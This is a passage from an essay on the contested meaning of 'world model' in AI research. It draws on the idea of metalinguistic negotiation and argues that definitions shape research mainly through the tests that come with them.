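The choice of definition may matter more than this suggests. The June 2026 survey *World Models* says the ambiguity is "not merely terminological", because it affects how researchers organise their work and judge progress. A video generator can be called a world model because it produces realistic clips, even if it takes no actions as input, while a small system that plans well in a simple environment may seem too narrow to be called one. The survey would call systems that predict the results of actions "predictive world models" and systems that produce realistic images or sound "generative world simulators".

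Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter. If a park bans vehicles, two wardens may agree about an electric scooter's weight and speed but disagree about whether it is a vehicle, and the answer decides whether its rider pays a fine. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that people can genuinely disagree even when they mean different things by the same word, because each is tacitly arguing for a way of using it. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. On their account, the wardens are negotiating what the rule should cover, even though they seem to be describing the scooter.

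People have reason to argue over what "world model" means because it has become a term of praise. Plunkett and Sundell mention the philosopher Charles Stevenson's older idea that people often try to change what a word describes while keeping the approval it carries. In his slides, LeCun advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models, and he told his audience at Brown that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested is wrong to count on them. His own company builds world models. If investors come to believe that intelligence needs a world model and that a language model can't be one, they may move money from language models to companies like his. Language model developers benefit if they persuade investors that their models already have world models.

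Choosing a definition of "world model" doesn't provide evidence about what a system can do. Whether the term covers any state representation or only systems with a separate input for actions, a language model would be no better or worse at predicting what happens when someone deletes a file, or at controlling a robot.

Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Her objection applies to Sutton and Patel. Even if they are negotiating over a word, it doesn't follow that either has a good reason for his preferred use. They would need some standard by which one use is better.

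The most useful sense of "world model" can depend on the purpose of the research. Someone who builds a robot needs LeCun's sense, because they need to know whether a system predicts the results of its movements. Someone who wants to know what a chatbot has inferred about its user needs Li's sense, and a transition model would not help. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* explains how the choice affects the research. Researchers who want understanding will test whether the internal state helps with control and explanation, and may accept poor pictures, while those who want prediction will test long simulated sequences and may accept a state that nobody can interpret.

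Definitions of "world model" therefore influence research mostly through the tests that come with them. Suppose a public agency funds work on world models. If it ranks applicants by how realistic their videos look, it will probably fund video generators, and if it ranks them by how often a robot reaches its goal, it will probably fund systems like V-JEPA 2-AC. It could get either result by specifying the test, without using the term "world model".
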